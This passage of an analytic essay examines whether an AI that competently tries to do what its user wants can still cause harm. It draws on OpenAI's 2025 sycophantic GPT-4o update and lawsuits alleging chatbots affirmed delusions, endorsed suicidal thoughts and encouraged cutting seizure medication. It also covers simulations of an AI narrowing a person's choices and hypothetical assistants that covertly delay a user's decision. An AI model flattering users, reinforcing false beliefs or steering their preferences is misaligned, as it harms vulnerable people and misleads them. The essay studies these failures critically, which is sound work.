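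OpenAI had warning signs before the release. Engineers had made many candidate versions and tested a handful on some users. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers from a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to validate people. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI followed the users' preference and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

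Users soon posted examples. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. One user claimed they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Another wrote that after an hour ChatGPT was insisting that the user was a divine messenger.

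By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI wrote in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The withdrawal only partly solved the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored version. The company did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

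### What OpenAI's explanation supports

The explanation points mainly to misalignment. OpenAI rewarded the model for pleasing users in the moment, and the model learned to do so, although OpenAI's written rules for its models already prohibited sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

Incompetence explains much less. The update had done well on tests of ability, and OpenAI expected new instructions to remove much of the harm overnight, without teaching the model any new facts. Ignorance can also be checked by asking a chatbot the same factual question with and without the user's opinion. Georgetown Law cites research in which models agreed with incorrect mathematical statements when users prompted them to. If a model answers correctly when the question is neutral but incorrectly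 when the user has stated a view, it knows the mathematics.

Errors that follow the user's opinion also do more damage than ordinary ones. Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that made up evidence at random, and it sometimes led unsuspecting users into false beliefs. A chatbot that made up evidence to support the user's opinion misled them significantly more often at every rate of fabrication. Random errors partly cancel out, but errors that match users' opinions keep pushing them the way they already lean.

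The people who tried HH preferred it, which supports calling its flattery faithful service. But the person who asked about the soggy cereal cafe had in effect carried out the test. If a chatbot praises a deliberately bad idea, its praise for a real one is no evidence that the idea is good. People who liked the flattery in the trial may not have known how easily the chatbot gave it out.

OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that the company had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, said the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. If that prompt caused some of the flattery, the model was partly following a badly written instruction rather than seeking approval.

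How far OpenAI intended the result is also debatable. The company was tracking how many people returned each day, and Gretchen Krueger, who used to work on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". If misalignment is defined by the developer's intentions, flattery is harder to call misaligned when the developer knowingly accepts it to get return visits. Those intentions don't matter on Christiano's definition, which is based on what the *user* wants.

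### How sycophantic chatbots are now

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. By October, OpenAI was offering a choice of personalities, and an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

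In the newest figures, for spring 2026, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, and the rate for relationship conversations later fell by half. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own product.

Other evidence is less encouraging but harder to interpret. Sharma and colleagues looked at Claude conversations that users chose to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May. The cause might be the models, a change in who submits ratings, or growing trust in AI. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this does not measure how often ChatGPT agreed with them. These numbers are not on a common scale, so they cannot establish which company's chatbot flatters people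 least.

### Beliefs that lead to self-harm

A person in despair may believe that nothing will ever improve, or that their family would be better off without them. They may ask a chatbot to agree, and thank it when it does. If their approval were enough to make the service faithful, agreeing would count as faithful service even though it could do them extreme harm.

The test gives a different answer. Someone who asks whether their family would be better off without them is asking about their family, and they learn nothing about it from an AI that would have agreed either way. Most people would want to know that before relying on the AI's answer.

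But a person in this state might reply that they no longer care whether the chatbot is sincere. An assistant should be very slow to accept that as what they want. Such despair often lifts when the crisis passes, though the person may be unable to imagine this at the time. Feinberg's standard for treating a choice as voluntary is also highest when the harm is as grave and irreversible as this. An assistant trying to do what this person wants beyond a single night would take the danger seriously and help them reach someone who could be with them, rather than agree with them.

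Misalignment and incompetence can easily occur together here. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may also fail to recognise an emergency that has built up over weeks. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

### The lawsuits

Several families have gone to court over deaths that they blame partly on chatbots. Their accounts of what the chatbots did are allegations.

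The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they accuse ChatGPT of systematically isolating him from the people he loved. They also allege that it validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which cites NBC News, the company said that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT.

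In February 2026 a California court in San Francisco consolidated this case with eleven others. The plaintiffs allege, among other things, that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among the first eight cases, over people aged 16 to 48. The litigation was still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

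A related pair of suits concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate is suing separately in state court. OpenAI asked a federal judge to stop his estate's case because the two overlapped. The judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that what caused her death is not necessarily the same question as what caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. As far as the sufficiency claim concerns harm to the principal, it applies only to him, because he was the one using the chatbot.

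*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 over a range of alleged illegal activities. The same month, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib filed a wrongful-death suit. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced troubling ideas about life and death, and that OpenAI failed to alert them after he brought up suicide (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026).

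On 27 October the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued as well. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her seizure medication and hide this from her doctors, and that it kept reassuring her as she described worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older model, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* adds that the company had not yet answered in court and had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February, a day after her death.

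Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, used a different defence when Megan Garcia sued it after the death of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot produces. The judge rejected this argument and let most of Garcia's claims proceed.

None of these defences is that the chatbot gave its users what they wanted. The misuse defence, that the user's conduct was the cause, is weak if, as the families allege, the chatbot strengthened the beliefs that led to that conduct. Pointing to better new models suggests that the old one had a fault, either in its aims or in its judgment. The allegations about Wan also show how the test applies to medical advice. Someone who describes a symptom and asks whether it is serious wants reassurance only if it is not serious. A chatbot that would reassure them in either case has not done what they asked, even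 if they are grateful.

### Cases that remain

The man who thinks his neighbours are tapping his phone is therefore a counterexample to the sufficiency claim only if he would still want the AI to agree with him after learning that its agreement was automatic. Few people who sincerely hold a belief would want that.

An AI can still serve its principal faithfully and leave them worse off when both make the same honest mistake, as with the loft insulation, or when the principal knowingly chooses comfort. For example, a woman might ask her assistant every evening to play a friend who takes her side in everything. She knows it is a game, and she keeps playing after the assistant warns her that she is seeing less of her real friends. If she ends up lonely, the assistant has done what she wanted.

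Sometimes a person asks to be given a false belief. A man with a fatal illness tells his assistant to assure him every morning that he will recover, and never to admit that he asked for this. He hopes to forget the arrangement eventually and believe the assurances. If this works, he will take each one as evidence, though he would reject it if he learned its source. But he knew the source when he gave the order, and he wanted the assurances anyway. He may have some happier months, but he may also die without having made a will or said goodbye to his brother.

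## Ways to restate the claim, and what each costs

The dying man who asked his assistant for false assurances and the woman who sold her house both got what they wanted, and both may be worse off for it. A defender of the sufficiency claim can reword it to handle these cases. A rewording repairs the claim if an AI that met the original two conditions would already behave as the new version requires; otherwise, it adds a condition.

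### Serve informed preferences

*An AI that competently tries to do what its principal would want, if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well, takes no action that we would judge bad.*

Restating the claim in terms of what the principal would want on reflection repairs it when the correction is small. A man who thinks his neighbours are tapping his phone has to learn only that the chatbot would have agreed with whatever he wrote, and in ordinary English we can already say that he didn't want that kind of agreement. The restatement adds a condition when the AI has to imagine what its principal would want after years of reflection, or if she cared more about her old age than she does now. Somebody must then decide what counts as reasoning well, and her own wishes don't settle that.

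The AI also has to discover these preferences, and it can't do so from behaviour alone. Suppose a man goes running every morning. He may enjoy running and be good at choosing what he enjoys, or he may hate it and reliably choose whatever he likes least. Both explanations fit everything he does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd second one.

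The AI needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes, and even fairly good assumptions can do harm. Suppose 5% of a woman's orders are mistaken, and her assistant suspects 90% of the mistaken ones and 10% of the sound ones. Then it rightly suspects 4.5% of all her orders and wrongly suspects 9.5%. If it asks before acting on those orders, she has to answer some unnecessary questions. If it silently does what it thinks she really wants, about two out of three of its corrections deny her something she had good reason to ask for.

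### Count warnings as part of competence

*An AI that tries to do what its principal wants takes no action that we would judge bad, provided its competence includes spotting likely mistakes, asking about them and accepting correction.*

The part about spotting mistakes and asking repairs the claim without adding a condition, because an assistant that is trying to help already has a reason to mention that the wedding is in July. The part about accepting correction does add a condition. Christiano came to think that an AI can be aligned without being corrigible, so a developer has to train for corrigibility as well.

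This version has little downside beyond the annoyance of extra questions, but it doesn't help people who already know what they are risking. Strengthening it to call a warning competent only if it works would be a mistake, because an assistant that scored points for stopping harmful sales would do better by telling the woman that the restaurant is certain to close than by telling her that the chance is 90%.

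### Promise only good decisions ex ante

*An AI that competently tries to do what its principal wants takes no action that the principal would have rejected at the time, given what anyone could then know.*

This restatement also fills a gap in Hubinger's definition, which never specified when we should judge an action. Under the restatement, the AI can place a favourable bet for each of a million people without wronging the 100,000 who lose.

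The loss falls on those 100,000 people, and none of them can easily check whether the decision was as good as the AI claimed. The woman sells only one house, and she could lose it whether the estimate of the risk was good or bad. Only someone with records of many similar forecasts, such as the developer, could tell which it was.

The promise also has to specify whether the principal endorses each action or the whole series. The self-torturer would approve of each turn of the dial beforehand but reject the series as a whole, so a promise about single actions does not protect her.

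### Cover only informed principals with stable preferences

*If the principal knows the relevant facts and has preferences that do not change, an AI that competently tries to do what they want takes no action that we would judge bad.*

This adds a condition that the principal has to meet, so it gives a developer nothing to build. It also leaves out most people. Kanwal and Tran bring together evidence that hunger and arousal change how people judge delays and risks, and that scarcity pushes them towards immediate relief. Preferences can even reverse just because time passes. Someone offered 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 may well plan to wait for the 110, then take the 100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

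People's most abstract values, such as security and benevolence, are steadier. But Kanwal and Tran note that these values shape broad patterns of choice without determining particular ones. The woman could care about both values all her life and still not know whether to sell her house.

The claim still fails if it is restricted to principals who know the relevant facts and have stable preferences. The self-torturer meets both conditions, yet she ends up in agony. The restriction also excludes people, such as someone in a mental health crisis, who are often those who most need their assistant to be safe.

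### Add a duty to protect agency

*An AI that competently tries to do what its principal wants, and also protects the principal's agency or wellbeing, takes no action that we would judge bad.*

This version openly adds a condition, which Catalin Mitelut, Ben Smith and Peter Vamplew argue for in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. By agency they mean having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve the one you choose. They distinguish this from feeling in control. Psychologists have found that people tend to feel they caused an event when it matches what they expected or intended, and that this feeling can be wrong. A person could therefore lose control to an AI and still feel that every choice was her own.

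Mitelut and colleagues give three reasons to expect this:

- An intent-aligned AI looks for actions that people will find acceptable, so it can succeed by convincing them instead of by doing what is good for them.
- The effects of a complex plan on someone's future options are hard to foresee. An AI that isn't specifically trying to predict them probably won't learn to.
- Predictable people with simple goals are easier to satisfy, so the AI has an incentive to make its principals simpler.

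The argument partly depends on an unusual definition. Mitelut and colleagues call an AI intent aligned if it chooses the actions it expects people to judge best, given their goals. This is close to how developers train chatbots. But Christiano would not say an AI is trying to do what people want if it talks them into accepting plans it knows they would otherwise reject.

Their remedy is to give the AI a second objective. It should choose the action a with the highest value of

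E(a) + K(a)

where E(a) is how well it expects its principal to judge the action and K(a) measures the agency that people would have afterwards. To calculate K, the AI adds up the value of all the goals still open to everyone the action affects. If the action has made a goal less valuable, it multiplies that goal's value by a factor ζ, which makes losses count for more than gains.

Suppose a woman's career is worth 10 to her and her music is worth 6. A new job would raise the value of her career to 15 and lower that of her music to 4, so a plain sum would rise from 16 to 19. If ζ is 0.2, the music counts for only 0.8 and the total falls to 15.8, which gives the AI some reason not to recommend the job.

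Mitelut and colleagues want the formula to allow for losses of agency that no gain could outweigh, but as written it doesn't. If the job made music impossible for her, music's value would be 0, and 0 multiplied by any ζ is still 0. Her total would fall only by the 6 that music was worth, so a large enough raise would make up for it. Subtracting a very large penalty for every lost goal would solve this problem.

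They accept that nobody could compute an action's effects on everyone's future options, so they suggest that AI systems instead check their plans against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

### What the simulations did and found

Mitelut and colleagues support their argument with very small simulations. In the simplest, a person chooses at random among four actions 10,000 times. An AI watches the results, keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and at each step favours the action with the highest estimate. The last column shows how often it favoured each action, averaged over ten runs.

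| Chance of a reward | Size of the reward | Average value | How often the AI favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 25% | 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 18% |

The four actions are equally good and the person has no favourite, but the AI does not favour them equally often. Each new result moves the AI's estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards that result, so estimates for actions with irregular rewards fluctuate. At this stage the AI has no influence on the person.

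In the next simulation, the value that the person places on each action drifts at random, without influence from an AI. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it thinks the person values most. Each recommendation also raises the value of that action by 1/200 of the size of the random influences. Over time, the person comes to choose one action almost exclusively. An AI that knows only the person's original values has a weaker effect of the same kind. Limiting how far the AI can shift any value preserves more of the person's choices.

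Such a small push can matter because it always goes in the same direction. Random steps of +1 or −1 mostly cancel out, so after 10,000 of them a value has typically moved only about 100 from where it started. If the AI adds 0.005 to the same value at each step, it has added 50 by then. And because the AI recommends whichever action is ahead, an action that gets an early lead by luck tends to keep it.

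These results are too weak to support the paper's general conclusion that such systems necessarily lead to loss of agency. One example can refute the idea that a truthful and well-meaning AI can never narrow someone's choices, but it can't show that all such AIs will. The researchers wrote the AI's influence into the model, so the simulations don't show whether real assistants have that influence or how strong it is. The model also leaves out boredom, friends with other suggestions, and the possibility that the person notices what is happening. Its AI takes no account of its effect on the person, though a more competent one might.

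The simulated person may not have been worse off, either. In the run shown in the paper, they received more reward with the AI than without it. They did lose options, but whether that is bad in itself depends on one's theory of wellbeing.

### Whether agency is already part of intent

A defender of the original claim can reply that people who ask an AI to cure cancer are also implicitly asking it not to take away their control over their lives. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that the AI must treat agency as a separate and primary class of goals, and that most safety research doesn't treat agency as an implicit part of intent anyway.

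The first half of that answer mostly repeats their position, and the second half is about what researchers do rather than what people want. In a footnote, they accept the implicit reading as long as the AI actually has the task of preserving people's long-term agency, in which case the two sides would build the same AI and disagree only about what to call it.

Their psychological argument is stronger. People who can't tell that they are losing agency won't complain about it, so an AI that learns what they want from their approval won't learn to protect their agency. If that is right, developers who rely on approval have to train the AI separately to protect users' agency, even when users sincerely want to keep it.

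### Norms for an assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the AI's target instead of adding a duty. They argue that preferences are a poor target because people construct them from reasons and values, and because preferences change over time and between contexts. They think an AI should meet the standards that suit its social role. These would be the standards for its task if the task is narrow, or the ideal of a good assistant if it is a general assistant.

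We already judge stockbrokers this way. The broker who had read about the flooded mine didn't need a theory of his client's deepest wishes to know that he should tell her. An assistant with similar norms would have told the woman that it expected the restaurant to close, and would not have told the man that he was right about his neighbours.

This proposal also adds a condition, because the norms come from outside the principal's wishes. They can suit some principals badly. The man who grew up among anxious relatives and wants an assistant that never raises concerns would have to put up with warnings that most other people value. Someone also has to choose the norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on them.

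Developers have taken only small steps in that direction. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Their views largely matched OpenAI's existing rules, and the company changed some rules where they did not. OpenAI consulted these people but still decided which changes to make.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

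The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company treats faithfulness to intent as the foundation, and wants its models to understand what people intend and value rather than follow instructions literally. OpenAI lists human agency separately, so it does not rely on faithfulness to intent alone to protect that agency.

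OpenAI asks its models to be open about their guesses at a person's informed preferences. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example in which a model helps someone compare job offers. The model may assume that the person still wants the predictable hours they once mentioned, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it. thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* adds that the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection. A model that doubts someone's real wishes should therefore ask about them rather than silently correct the request.

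Users may explicitly ask for a one-sided answer, but Infobae reports that a model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it. Under this rule, it could write the widower a letter in his late wife's voice if he asked, but it could not assume that a frightened man wants to hear that his neighbours are spying on him. OpenAI extended its guidance to delusions and mania in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Its models should acknowledge people's feelings without reinforcing baseless beliefs.

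Some of the rules protect users whether or not they want protection. In the same update, OpenAI added a section at the "root" level, which users cannot override, that discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model. This rule might restrict the woman who has her assistant play a friend every evening, even though she knows it is a game.

OpenAI has become more permissive about irreversible actions. In September 2025 it told its models to minimise and disclose such actions, and to prefer approaches that people can reverse. The October 2026 version of this guidance made it a user-level principle, and thezvi points out that a user can explicitly override it. The woman in the restaurant case could therefore tell the model to sell the house without looking for a plan she could undo.

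Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue, whereas thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to care about people's long-term wellbeing and to avoid flattery. It accepts reliance on Claude that people would endorse on reflection. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally put that person's autonomy ahead of their welfare.

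Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec. On the day it published this version, OpenAI announced an update to make GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT, but according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. The commentary by thezvi criticises many of the Spec's new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. A principal who hears the warning and insists is one of those hard cases, because being faithful to their intent then conflicts with minimising harm.

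### Paternalism and emptiness

An AI can protect someone who already knows the facts only by acting against what she has asked for. How bad this is depends partly on how the AI does it. If the assistant declines to sell the house and says so, the woman can still call an estate agent. That option helps her less if a few companies supply nearly all assistants and train them all to decline. If the assistant secretly delays the sale until the brother no longer needs the money, it has taken the decision away from her. Published rules give some protection against this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that people need to understand how and why an AI treats them as it does, so they can question it.

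A duty to protect agency can be paternalistic even though it leaves people with more options than a duty to protect wellbeing, because people often want to give up options. An AI that penalised every lost option would penalise marrying, having children and donating a kidney. Mitelut and colleagues think AI systems, rather than humans, must increasingly judge effects on agency. They also suggest that AIs that choose people's goals for them may turn out to be safer than AIs that pursue the goals people choose, but an AI that chose its principal's goals would no longer be serving that principal.

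The other main drawback is that some restatements make the claim empty, because no case could count against it. This happens if informed preferences exclude every harm by definition, if an AI must prevent every harm to count as competent, or if the duty to protect wellbeing always takes priority.

The table applies the five restatements to five people: the woman who heard the warning and still sold her house; a man who knew the odds and lost one of the million bets; the self-torturer; Derek, who hated being a poet once his assistant had helped him become one; and the man who believed his neighbours were tapping his phone. "Prevented" means an AI that met the new standard would not have contributed to the harm. "Excused" means the AI would still have contributed, but under the restated claim this is not bad. "Excluded" means the claim no longer covers that principal. "Remains" means the case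 is still a counterexample for anyone who judges the AI by how things turned out.

| Restatement | Warned principal who insists | Lost gamble | Cumulative regret | Changed preferences | Affirmed delusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed preferences (a repair if the idealising is slight) | Remains: she knows the risk and still wants to sell | Remains: he knew the odds | Remains: she knew where the dial led | Remains: Derek may have had no false beliefs | Prevented: he would not want automatic agreement |
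| Warning, asking and correction (a repair, except for correction) | Remains: the warning did not change her mind | Remains: a warning would tell him nothing new | Sometimes prevented, if she sets a limit at the start and keeps to it | Partly prevented: he can stop the AI once he hates the life | Prevented: the AI would tell him what the evidence shows |
| Endorsed ex ante (a repair) | Excused: she accepted the risk | Excused: it was a good bet | Excused turn by turn, but remains if we judge the whole series | Excused: he endorsed the plan at the start | Prevented: he would not have agreed to this beforehand |
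| Informed principals with stable preferences (adds a condition on the principal) | Remains, if her preferences are stable | Remains, if his preferences are stable | Remains: her preferences never change | Excluded | Excluded |
| Duty to protect agency or wellbeing (adds a condition on the AI) | Prevented only if the AI refuses her request | Prevented only if the AI refuses a good bet | Prevented if the AI refuses to turn the dial past some point | Depends on whether the duty is to the earlier or the later Derek | Prevented |
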